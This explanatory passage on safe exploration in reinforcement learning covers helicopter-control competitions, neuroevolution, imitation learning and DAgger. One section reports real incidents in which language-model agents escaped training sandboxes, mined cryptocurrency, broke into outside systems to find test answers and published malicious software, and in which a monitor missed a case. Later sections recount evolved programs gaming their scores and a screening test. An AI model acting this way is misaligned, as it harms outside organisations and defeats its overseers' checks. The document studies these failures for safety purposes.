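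They tested the method on three navigation tasks built with Safety Gym, running each experiment ten times. Only their method and one competitor, EGPO, stayed within the cost limit throughout training, and EGPO had help from an expert already trained on the real task. Starting the learner with a pretrained safe policy and letting it adapt by itself did not keep it safe. When only the student collected experience, it exceeded the cost limit early in training. When only the guide did, the student failed to learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task.

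The result is weaker than "safe throughout training" suggests, because the limit is again on average cost and the guide takes over only after an unsafe step. That is acceptable if an unsafe step means clipping a hazard zone, but too late if it means a crash, so a helicopter would need a version that switches earlier. The "real" task in these experiments was also a simulation, so they did not test what happens when the physics differ.

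### When the sandbox is a real computer

Language-model agents complete tasks by writing and running commands on a computer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning by giving them many tasks and rewarding success. The agents practise in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated from other systems. A simulated helicopter can't damage a real one, but commands in a sandbox run on real hardware and can reach other people's systems if the isolation fails.

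*Let It Flow* (2025) describes such a failure in ROME, an agent trained on Alibaba's infrastructure. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged security violations coming from the training servers. The team first suspected an ordinary security incident, such as an outside break-in, but the alerts coincided with training episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had probed internal networks, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. The agent's tasks neither included nor required any of this. The team reports that it diverted computing power, raised costs, and created legal and reputational exposure. They responded by creating training examples in which an agent handles a security risk safely.

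OpenAI (2026) disclosed a more serious incident from July 2026, in which its models escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production server workers, accessed credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. A monitoring tool had raised an alert about a similar test on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

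The break-in happened during testing, but OpenAI found earlier signs of the behaviour in training. Agents had sometimes completed tasks by tampering with systems they were not meant to touch, and had received reward for it. Such out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. If an agent gets reward only for success and no permitted action can succeed, continued exploration leads it towards forbidden actions.

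The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. A configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to break out. Their instructions had described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. In one incident, the model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and found no others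 of similar severity.

Anthropic at first regarded these incidents as closer to operational failures than to training failures, but its follow-up assessment concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited the record of the malicious-software incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

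Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives experimental evidence that flawed training tasks can produce this kind of behaviour. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating or could be made to do so. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment doesn't establish what caused the real incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause, and the biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined.

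Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a monitor that can block an action before it runs. It now asks outside testers to try to break their own sandboxes first and to confirm that every task has a solution. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false. When Anthropic ran one new set of monitors on the incident records, the monitors missed the malicious-software case because they relied on the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

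## Searching with a population of candidate policies

An agent that trains in a simulator still needs a way to search for a good policy. One method is population search, which keeps many candidate policies, scores each over whole episodes, and makes new ones by varying the best. Some candidates may crash during the search, but the policy that engineers finally use can be one that never crashed. This protects people and machines only if the other candidates' crashes do no harm.

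### How a genetic algorithm trains a neural network

Genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, are the best-known form of population search. They suit neural networks because a list of numbers, the weights, determines how a network turns states into actions. Koppejan and Whiteson (2011), in *Neuroevolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Generalized Control of Simulated Helicopters*, evolved policies for the hovering task. In their version, nine numbers describe the helicopter's state. Their simplest network connects each of these numbers to each of the four controls, so it has 36 connection weights.

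Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual steps:

1. **First generation.** The algorithm creates a population of networks, perhaps 50, usually with random weights.
2. **Fitness.** Each network controls the system for one or more episodes. Its fitness is a single score for the whole trial, such as the total reward.
3. **Selection.** The algorithm picks parents, favouring high fitness. In tournament selection it draws a few networks at random, keeps the fittest of them, and repeats this until it has enough parents.
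4. **Crossover.** It combines the weights of two parents, for instance by taking the first 20 from one and the other 16 from the other.
5. **Mutation.** It adds small random numbers to the child's weights.
6. **Replacement.** The children replace the less fit networks, while the best few, called the elite, often survive unchanged. The algorithm then returns to step 2.

Crossover between two good neural networks can produce a bad one. Suppose two parents both fly a drone well, but one uses its first internal unit to correct sideways drift and its second to control height, while the other has these units in the opposite order. A child that takes its first unit from one parent and its second from the other may have two units for drift and none for height. This is called the permutation problem, and it is one reason *Evolved Neuromorphic Control for High Speed Divergence-based Landings of MAVs*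 (2020), which evolved landing controllers for small drones, used only mutation.

Neuroevolution is the evolution of neural networks. *Playing Atari with few neurons* points out that the network changes only between episodes. An evolving helicopter policy therefore needs no random actions in flight, unlike an epsilon-greedy agent. But each new candidate policy is untested, and one that responds wrongly to a gust will do so every time it meets one.

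### What happens to the candidates

Koppejan and Whiteson needed tens of thousands of flights to evolve a strong policy for a single wind setting. If only 1% of candidates crashed, each would have an exploration risk of 1%, but 20,000 flights would destroy about 200 helicopters, so the risk per candidate greatly understates the total damage. Crashes in a simulator cost nothing, and a laboratory may be able to lose a few cheap robots, but losing 200 real helicopters would be far too expensive.

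The search can also end because too many agents die. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben simulated 500 agents that had to tell edible plants from poisonous ones, and agents that ran out of energy died permanently. With evolution alone, the population was extinct after about 1,000 time steps, because most agents died before they reached the minimum reproductive age of 1,000. Letting agents learn during their lifetimes kept the population alive longer. However, the agents at first also learned to avoid mating, because it used energy, and the population had almost died out after 15,000 steps. A fixed reward for mating solved that problem. The simulated world was harsh, with more poison than food, but a physical population must also replace its losses faster than they occur.

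Some researchers evolve controllers on physical robots from the start, an approach called embodied evolution. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, warns that a mutation of a safe controller can be unsafe. He argues that learning what is dangerous seems to require an accurate model that identifies catastrophes, labelled examples of every cause of danger, or experience under an overseer who stops unsafe actions. A genetic algorithm provides none of these by itself.

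*How to Evolve Safe Control Strategies* describes an algorithm that evolves finite-state machines, controllers with a limited set of modes and rules for switching between them. A program called a model checker first tests whether each controller satisfies safety properties that the designers have written in a formal language. The algorithm discards any controller that fails and tries the others on the physical system. The check is mathematically certain, but it covers only the properties the designers wrote down, and only as far as the formal description matches the physical system. Model checking is also much harder for a neural network with continuous inputs than for a finite-state machine with few modes.

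### The 2008 helicopter competition

The 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition included a hovering event in which every flight counted towards the score, so crashes during learning were penalised as heavily as crashes afterwards. Competitors received ten practice versions of the task, each with a different steady wind of up to 5 m/s along each of two axes. The test consisted of 15 runs of 1,000 flights, each run with a new wind that the agent did not know.

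A single policy could survive all the winds but not fly well in all of them, so the agent had to adapt. The 1,000 flights in each test run were far too few to evolve a new policy, so Koppejan and Whiteson evolved one beforehand for each of the ten practice winds. In each test run they flew every policy once and used the best for the remaining 990 flights. Their entry won without a crash. Of the six entries that finished, only one other avoided crashing, and every rival ended with at least a hundred times as much penalty.

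The ten trial flights were safe because of how Koppejan and Whiteson had prepared the policies. The competition software came with a baseline controller that hovered poorly but never crashed, and they seeded evolution with it instead of starting from random weights. They also used a network layout that experts had designed for helicopters. None of the policies with this layout crashed in any of the ten practice winds, even though each had evolved in only one of them. Policies with the simpler 36-weight layout often crashed in unfamiliar winds, although they too had evolved from the baseline. Seeding also made evolution faster. Without it, most attempts with the expert layout eventually produced policies about as good, but a few got stuck with very bad ones.

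After the competition, Koppejan and Whiteson tried evolving policies in a learned model. The agent recorded one flight under a safe general-purpose policy, fitted equations of motion to the record, evolved a policy in the resulting model, and then used that policy to fly the real helicopter. One flight was often too little data for a reliable model, and this approach did worse than the ten ready-made policies. It did better than the winning method when the agent refitted the model after each flight, until the real helicopter performed at least as well as the model predicted. Evolution was useful only for finding policies, because ordinary linear regression fitted the model faster and more accurately.

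In *Genetic programming for generalised helicopter hovering control*, Dracopoulos and Effraimidis (2012) used another evolutionary method, genetic programming, to evolve controllers and found that these performed similarly to the 2008 winner.

A team from the Complutense University of Madrid took more risk by evolving its policies during the test flights themselves. *Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Martín H. and de Lope, 2009) presents the team's method. According to Koppejan and Whiteson, the team seeded the population with the baseline controller and allowed crossover and mutation to make only very small changes. The entry matched the eventual winner for about a third of the competition, but it crashed three times and finished fourth. Three crashes in 15,000 flights is a remarkably low rate for evolution without a simulator, although each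 crash would have wrecked a real helicopter.

### The 2009 competition and the fallback that failed

In 2009 the organisers made the wind vary during each flight. Along each axis it followed

$$w_t = A \sin(f t + \phi) + c,$$

where the amplitude $A$, frequency $f$, phase $\phi$ and centre $c$ differed from run to run. The competitors did not know this formula.

The change undermined the method that had won in 2008. When Koppejan and Whiteson evolved ten policies for the new practice winds and tried each in winds it had not evolved for, about 10% of runs included a crash. The version with a learned model had no crashes in 80 runs, but because its equations assumed a steady wind, it collected about twice as much penalty per flight as the ten-policy method did when that method avoided crashing.

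They therefore combined the two in a hybrid:

1. From the ten evolved policies, they took the two whose practice winds had produced policies that never crashed elsewhere. Each flew one flight.
2. The agent fitted a model to those two flights and ran evolution in it three times. Each of the three resulting policies then flew one flight.
3. The best of the five policies flew the rest of the run.
4. At every control step, a detector checked whether position, speed or rate of rotation along any axis had gone beyond 0.5 (in metres, metres per second and radians per second). If so, a fallback policy took over, and after the flight the agent replaced the offending policy with a newly evolved one.

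These thresholds were strict, since a drift of half a metre is a fortieth of the distance that counts as a crash. The fallback was a policy that had evolved in still air and had never crashed in practice.

The hybrid did best in 19 of the 20 test runs. On the third flight of the last run, the hybrid was trying out a policy from its learned model when the helicopter entered a dangerous state. The detector worked and the fallback took over, but the fallback could not steady the helicopter. The penalty for that crash put the hybrid in second place. An updated version of the Madrid team's evolutionary agent won, although it had collected 85% more penalty than the hybrid over the first 19 runs. García and Fernández later compared this evolutionary method with their own learner, which had a teacher.

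Koppejan and Whiteson then tested whether they had simply been unlucky:

| Method | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|
| Ten evolved policies, as in 2008 | 2.67% |
| Hybrid, with the still-air policy as fallback | 1% |
| Hybrid, with the baseline controller as fallback | 0 of 300 |

They report 60 runs for each of the first two rates, but no whole number of crashes in 60 runs gives 1% or 2.67%. Both rates fit 300 runs, with three and eight crashes respectively. If the hybrid's true crash rate was 1%, it had an 18% chance of crashing at least once in the 20 competition runs, so its failure was only moderately unlucky.

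The detector had raised the alarm well before the crashes, but the fallback, the still-air policy, had evolved to hover accurately and was not robust enough to rescue a helicopter already in trouble. The practice winds had been too easy to expose this weakness. The baseline controller flew less accurately but had no crashes in 300 runs, though its true crash rate could still be as high as about 1%. Whether an alarm comes early enough depends on the fallback, because one controller can recover from states in which another would crash. Engineers therefore need to test the fallback from the states in which it will take over, as well as from a steady hover.

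### When no policy is safe in every helicopter

In both competitions, some policies survived every wind. Koppejan and Whiteson built a harder version with no wind but a different helicopter in each run. Twelve parameters govern how the helicopter responds to its controls, and the simulator drew each from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30% of its usual value. No single policy could reliably avoid crashing with every helicopter, so even the first flight, which the agent needs to fit a model, was dangerous.

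The best available option was to evolve a policy that made this first flight as safe as possible, by scoring each candidate on several randomly drawn helicopters. One flight per candidate was not enough, because a bad policy could be tested on a helicopter that was easy to fly. Good results required at least five flights per candidate, which made evolution slow.

To save flights, Koppejan and Whiteson adapted a technique called a selection race. In each generation, 50 candidates competed for 20 places as parents. The algorithm computed a confidence interval around each candidate's average score and flew each candidate up to ten times, stopping early if it could accept or reject it. It accepted a candidate once its lower bound was above the upper bounds of at least 30 others, and rejected one once its upper bound was below the lower bounds of at least 20 others.

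The usual way to calculate such an interval without assumptions about the distribution of scores is Hoeffding's bound. After $t$ flights it gives a margin of

$$\pm\, R\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2/(1-\delta)\big)}{2t}},$$

where $R$ is the range of possible scores and $\delta$ is the confidence level. A flight could score anything from zero to about minus 10 million, so at 95% confidence the margin after ten flights is still about 4.3 million. Differences between good policies were far smaller, and the race would never have ended. Koppejan and Whiteson switched to a narrower interval that assumes normally distributed scores.

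That assumption is weakest where safety matters most. A policy that crashes once in 100 flights has a 90% chance of completing ten without a crash, and its ten similar scores will then produce a narrow interval that doesn't reflect the risk of a crash. Racing still helped. On 100 new helicopters, agents that made their first flight with a race-evolved policy did significantly better than those using a policy evolved for the standard helicopter. When every candidate instead got five flights, with the same total number of simulated flights, the improvement was not significant. The experiment also assumed that the agent knew the distribution the helicopters came from, which the designers of a real machine may not know.

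### Making mutations less dangerous

The Madrid team kept its mutations small in every direction. Lehman suggests adjusting mutations more selectively, so that safe parents are more likely to have safe children. Mutations of the same size can have very different effects, since one weight may hardly matter while another determines how the aircraft responds close to a stall.

Gavra and van Kampen built this into a controller for a simulated Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. Their method evolves a population of 10 or 50 networks. Alongside it, another network learns from the whole population's experience by gradient updates, and after each generation a copy of it replaces the least fit member. Mutation draws each new weight $\theta_j'$ from a normal distribution around the old one,

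$$\theta_j' \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\theta_j,\; \frac{\sigma}{s_j}\right), \qquad s_j = \sqrt{\sum_k \Big(\sum_{x \in C} \frac{\partial \pi_k(x)}{\partial \theta_j}\Big)^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the overall strength of mutation, and $\pi_k(x)$ is the setting of control $k$ in state $x$. The set $C$ contains recorded moments just before the aircraft entered a dangerous state. A state is dangerous if the roll is at least 60 degrees or the angle between the wing and the oncoming air is at least 11 degrees. If changing weight $j$ would strongly alter the controls at the moments in $C$, its sensitivity $s_j$ is large and its mutation is small.

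If a weight pushes a control up in one dangerous state and down in another, the two effects cancel in the formula's inner sum and the weight looks harmless. The method also needs records of danger before it can calculate anything, so it cannot protect the first candidates. Early in training, flights often ended prematurely. Gavra and van Kampen acknowledge that unsafe exploration is "only discouraged and not prohibited".

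After training, the evolved controllers tracked their commands better than a controller trained by gradient updates alone in nine of ten conditions, including iced wings and a damaged elevator. The exception was a jammed rudder. The population of 50 needed five million interactions with the simulator, while the gradient method needed one million. All the flights were simulated, so the results are stronger evidence that the finished policies are robust than that the method learns safely. More recent flight-control work at the same university, Delft, also combines methods. *Safe & Intelligent Control* (Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen, 2025) merges two reinforcement learning algorithms in a fault-tolerant controller, and *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia, 2026) develops a hybrid learner for the Citation II.

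### Repertoires evolved before anything breaks

The winning entry in 2008 had ten policies ready, few enough to try them all. With thousands of policies, a robot can cover many more situations but needs a way to choose which to try. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) developed such a method for a six-legged robot that had to keep walking after damage.

1. Before the robot went into use, an evolutionary search in a simulator produced about 13,000 gaits. It sorted them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, and kept the fastest gait it found for each combination.
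2. When the real robot slowed down, it tried the gait with the most promising combination of predicted speed and uncertainty.
3. It measured the actual speed and corrected its predictions for that gait and for similar ones. If a gait that relied on the middle left leg failed, the predictions for others that relied on that leg went down too.
4. It stopped when a gait reached at least 90% of the best speed it still predicted for any other.

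With four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute. The table gives median speeds in metres per second, next to those of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by trial |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
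| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The repertoire was essential. When Cully and colleagues let the same kind of trial-and-error search adjust the gait's 36 parameters directly, it found no working gait.

The simulator did not have to model the damage, because the real trials showed which of its predictions no longer held. This helps address the simulator gap, but the robot chooses its trials for speed and information, with no separate limit on harm. A walking robot can stumble eight times and carry on, but a helicopter with a damaged rotor would need a repertoire that excluded dangerous policies in advance, as Koppejan and Whiteson did when they kept only the two most reliable of their ten.

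### How selection spreads luck and loopholes

Selection copies policies that scored well, even if they were only lucky. Suppose that policy A always scores −100, while policy B scores −99 except in the 2% of flights in which it crashes and scores −1,000,000. B is far worse on average, at about −20,000. But in a tournament between the two based on one flight each, B wins 98% of the time. With ten flights each, B still wins 82% of the time, and with 100 it wins 13%. A larger crash penalty would not change these win rates, because a tournament depends only on which score is higher.

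Larger tournaments make a lucky score spread faster. If one network in a population of 50 has the top score and its copies keep that score, the copies make up about 92% of the population after seven generations with tournaments of two, and after three with tournaments of five. Robb and Hougen saw this effect in *On Reinforcement Learning, Nurturing, and the Evolution of Risk Neutrality*, where simulated agents chose between a safe reward and a gamble. They used tournaments of two because larger ones, up to five, favoured individuals whose gambles had succeeded by luck and made the whole population risk-seeking.

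Retesting is the standard remedy for lucky scores. *Evolved Neuromorphic Control for High Speed Divergence-based Landings of MAVs* retested the surviving parents in every generation with newly drawn noise, delays and motor speeds, so that a controller could not survive for long on one easy draw. The best controllers then made 250 landings in random conditions. These tests measured typical performance and its spread, but 250 landings can easily miss a failure that happens once in 1,000.

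More testing does not help when the score is wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases, including one about a safety system. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls their braking pressure. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

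The solutions braked with enormous force. The simulator stored force as a number of limited size, and a value too large to fit could roll over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress and gave a perfect score to a controller that would have torn a real aircraft apart. A random variation could trigger this overflow without any knowledge of the simulator, and selection then favored it for its high score. If each new candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a loophole, a search through 20,000 candidates will find it about 86% of the time.

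Candidates that share a computer can also corrupt one another's scores. In another case that Lehman and colleagues describe, an algorithm was evolving repairs for faulty software, and the score measured how closely each program's output matched a set of target files. One candidate deleted the files, which left the scoring code with nothing to compare, so it gave every candidate a perfect score. Running each candidate in a fresh copy of the environment would have protected the other candidates' scores, but the one that deleted its files would still have received a perfect score.

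In *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2020) found that rewards designed for reinforcement learning are not necessarily effective for evolution, and vice versa. Engineers who switch between the two methods therefore need to check again what the highest-scoring policies do.

Candidates can evolve to pass even a separate screening test. Charles Ofria, whose experiment Lehman and colleagues also recount, wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to replicate faster. He put every mutant in an isolated test and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as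 the normal environment. Programs then evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so some passed by chance. He succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any program that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

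## Starting from the behaviour of another agent

Every new candidate in a population search is untested, and some crash. If another agent can already do the task, a learner can start from that agent's behaviour. It can copy the agent's actions, use recordings of them to build a model of the system, or watch the agent act in an environment they share.

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem, in which the learner predicts the demonstrator's action in each state. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe its most basic version:

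1. The demonstrator performs the task $n$ times, and engineers record the state $s$ and the action $a$ at each of the $H$ steps in a run.
2. The engineers choose a set of candidate policies $\Pi$, such as every possible setting of the weights in a particular neural network.
3. The learner finds the policy in $\Pi$ that disagrees least often with the recordings:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \frac{1}{nH} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\left[\pi(s_t^i) \neq a_t^i\right]$$

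The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the policy and the demonstrator choose different actions and 0 otherwise. For continuous controls such as a helicopter's, the learner can instead minimise the squared difference between the policy's setting and the demonstrator's.

Behavioural cloning needs no reward, and the learner takes no actions while it trains, so it can't cause a crash until someone runs the finished policy.

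### Why small copying errors grow

The recordings contain only states that the demonstrator reached. Suppose a pilot keeps a helicopter within half a metre of its target, and a cloned policy copies the pilot almost perfectly there. Eventually the policy makes a small error and the helicopter drifts a metre away. No recording covers that position, so the next action is little better than a guess. A bad guess takes the helicopter two metres away, where the recordings are even less useful. A very skilled pilot can make this worse, because the recordings may then contain no examples of recovering from drift.

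Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to the standard machine learning assumption that examples in training and in use come from the same source. This assumption fails in imitation learning because the policy's own actions affect which states come next.

They also worked out how much damage this can do. Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

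$$J_c(\hat\pi) \le J_c(\pi^*) + H^2 \epsilon,$$

where $J_c$ is the expected total cost of a run and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy.

With an error rate of 0.001 and runs of 100 steps, the extra cost can reach $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$. The chance of at least one error in a run is at most $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$. In the worst case, the error comes at the first step and spoils all 100 steps, which gives $0.1 \times 100 = 10$. If errors are equally likely at every step, about half the run remains on average, so the extra cost is about 5. Either way, it grows quadratically, because doubling the length of a run doubles both the chance of an error and the number of steps it can spoil.

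An average extra cost of 10 could mean that one run in ten fails completely. The bound is weaker for longer runs. A full hovering flight has 6,000 steps, so an error rate of 0.001 gives a bound of 36,000, which is useless because the cost can't exceed 6,000. Guaranteeing an average extra cost below 1 would require an error rate below one in 36 million.

### Labelling the learner's own states

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the missing examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's procedure is as follows:

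1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings, as in behavioural cloning.
2. The learner runs its current policy. In one version, the demonstrator still chooses some of the actions, with a probability that shrinks from round to round.
3. The demonstrator says which action would have been right in each state that the learner reached.
4. The learner adds these labelled states to all the earlier ones and trains again on the whole set.
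5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

A helicopter one metre off target now appears in the training data, along with the pilot's correction.

The benefit depends on how easily the demonstrator could recover from the learner's mistakes. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. A policy with an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the states that it visits itself then satisfies

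$$J_c(\hat\pi) \le J_c(\pi^*) + u H \epsilon.$$

If $u$ is 1, the extra cost in the example is at most $1 \times 100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$, compared with 10 for cloning. DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant that does not grow with the length of the run but could be larger than 0.1, and it requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to $uH$. The comparison assumes an error rate of 0.001 in both cases, but that rate may be harder to reach over the wider range of states that the learner visits.

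If one wrong action puts the helicopter in a supercritical state, even the best pilot can't save it. Then $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound goes back to $H^2\epsilon$. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible mistakes, which matter most for safety.

DAgger also finds new states by letting an imperfect policy act. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a fall does no real damage. On a real aircraft, an early policy might crash before the pilot could label the correct actions, which is one reason some robot systems combine demonstrations with live correction.

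### Whether quadratic growth is inevitable

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that every algorithm has quadratic growth in some problems, even if it can query the demonstrator as it learns. DAgger is therefore no better than cloning in the worst case.

Foster and colleagues show that cloning can be as good as DAgger in more favourable cases. They analyse cloning that minimises the logarithmic loss, $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is large when the policy gives a recorded action a low probability. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner uses one rule for the whole run, then the learner's shortfall for a given number of demonstrations grows at most in proportion to $H$.

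The intuition comes from counting whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose a candidate policy would differ from the demonstrator's actions at some point in one run out of ten. Its chance of matching all 100 recorded runs is about 1 in 38,000, however long they are, so the recordings will almost certainly rule it out. Foster and colleagues also cloned policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With rewards scaled to allow for length, longer runs did not make the copies worse.

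This result is compatible with the figure of 10, because Ross and Bagnell start from a fixed error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues start from a fixed number of demonstrations. It also depends on two conditions that a real pilot may not meet. The set $\Pi$ must contain the demonstrator's policy, and the demonstrator's actions must not vary at random, as a person's do, or quadratic growth can return. Foster and colleagues accept that cloning can be unstable in practice and that labelling the learner's own states may help for reasons not covered by existing theory.

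### Apprenticeship learning

A pilot's recordings also contain information about the helicopter itself. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, use them to learn how the helicopter responds to its controls, and then let the agent find its own policy:

1. The pilot flies the task several times. Engineers record the states and actions and estimate the pilot's average return.
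2. The learner fits a model of the helicopter's responses to all the flights recorded so far.
3. It finds a policy that is close to the best possible in that model.
4. The policy flies the real helicopter for a number of trials.
5. If its average return is about as good as the pilot's, learning stops. Otherwise the learner adds the new flights to its records and goes back to step 2.

Koppejan and Whiteson later used a similar loop on their simulated helicopters, refitting the model after each flight.

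Abbeel and Ng proposed apprenticeship learning as an alternative to algorithms such as E³, which send the agent to poorly understood states until it has an accurate model of everything it can reach. For a helicopter, that includes the states that lead to crashes. In apprenticeship learning, the agent never tries an action just to see what happens, because each policy it flies is its best current attempt at the task.

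This can work because a model only has to be accurate in the places that a policy visits. Suppose the model's prediction error is at most $\kappa$ in a well-modelled region, and the policy has a probability $\eta$ of leaving that region during a run. If no step can earn more than $R_{\max}$, the policy's real return $J_r$ and its predicted return $\hat J_r$ differ by at most

$$\left|J_r(\pi) - \hat J_r(\pi)\right| \le H^2 \kappa R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max}.$$

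For runs of 100 steps with rewards of up to 1, a prediction error of 0.0001 and a 1% chance of leaving the region, the difference is at most 2 points out of a possible 100.

After enough demonstrations, the model is accurate wherever the pilot usually flies, so it predicts the pilot's return correctly. The learner could always choose the pilot's policy, so the policy it chooses must have a predicted return at least as high. If that policy then does clearly worse than the pilot's on the real helicopter, its predicted return was too high because it visited states or tried actions for which the model was inaccurate. The failed flight supplies data about those states and actions, which improves the model. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows at most polynomially with the number of states or, for a class of continuous systems, with the number of state variables.

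Even poor demonstration flights are enough if they pass through the states a good policy would visit, because the proof requires the model to be accurate for at least one good policy.

The method still explores, because its failed attempts take it to unfamiliar states. The theorem limits how many attempts fail but not how badly, and a policy that performs well in the model could still crash the helicopter on its first flight. Abbeel and Ng argue only that policies trying to do the task well "tend to be more benign" than policies designed to explore, and their own experience supports this. Their first crash happened when a human pilot, exploring the helicopter's limits, pushed the control sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. Since then, they had flown many dozens of policies optimised for a task, and none had deliberately jerked the helicopter back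 and forth like this.

### Results on real helicopters

In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues used a pilot's flights to train a controller for a Yamaha R-50, a helicopter about 3.6 metres long. An earlier controller, trained with a different learning algorithm, had flown this helicopter in simulation but failed on the real aircraft. Because a crash could cost about $70,000, they checked their model of the helicopter carefully before relying on it.

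They fitted the model to 339 seconds of the pilot's flying and tested it on another 140 seconds. The model predicted the most likely next state and a range of error, and they checked that the real helicopter rarely went outside that range. Then they optimised a small neural network for hovering, scoring each setting of its weights on 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds. Every setting faced the same random disturbances, so none could score well just by facing easier ones.

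The controller kept the helicopter stable on its first real flight and held a steadier hover than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha to fly the R-50. Ng and colleagues then trained it to fly three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a competition for radio-controlled helicopters. In one, the helicopter flies in a circle while keeping its nose pointed at the centre.

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* extended this approach by using a pilot's flights to help find both a model and a reward function. The optimised controller performed the first autonomous forward flip and sideways roll on a real radio-controlled helicopter. It also flew tail-in and nose-in funnels.

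The learner in these projects practised in a model, so most of its mistakes did no damage. The successful flights are strong evidence that a few minutes of recorded flying can be enough to train a controller, but there were too few flights to show that crashes are rare.

### Learning by watching other agents

Cloning and apprenticeship learning both require someone to record demonstrations. An agent may also be able to learn from others doing their own tasks nearby.

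Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, placed a learner in a simulated pair of rooms with an expert that knew which of eight corners held the goal. The learner received reward only for reaching the goal, not for following the expert. The expert's presence made no difference when the learner could see the goal. When it couldn't, the learner came to follow the expert, and still did so in a set of nine rooms it had never seen. In these experiments, the learner followed the expert because it lacked information, not because wrong moves were penalised.

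Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of a penalty. Their agents had to visit three identical-looking tiles repeatedly in a hidden order. The first tile in an episode always earned them 1 point, as did each later tile in the right order, but a tile out of order lost them 1.5. After the first tile, a blind guess between the other two lost 0.25 points on average. A correct guess revealed the order and made further rewards possible, but an agent that hadn't learned to use this information was better off stopping after the first tile, and agents that trained alone did so.

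Agents using the standard algorithm PPO also stopped after one tile, even when they trained beside experts. Ndousse and colleagues explain that such an algorithm learns from rewards, so an agent that watches an expert succeed but earns nothing itself has little to learn from. They gave the agents a second objective, to predict what they would see next. To predict well, an agent has to learn how the experts move.

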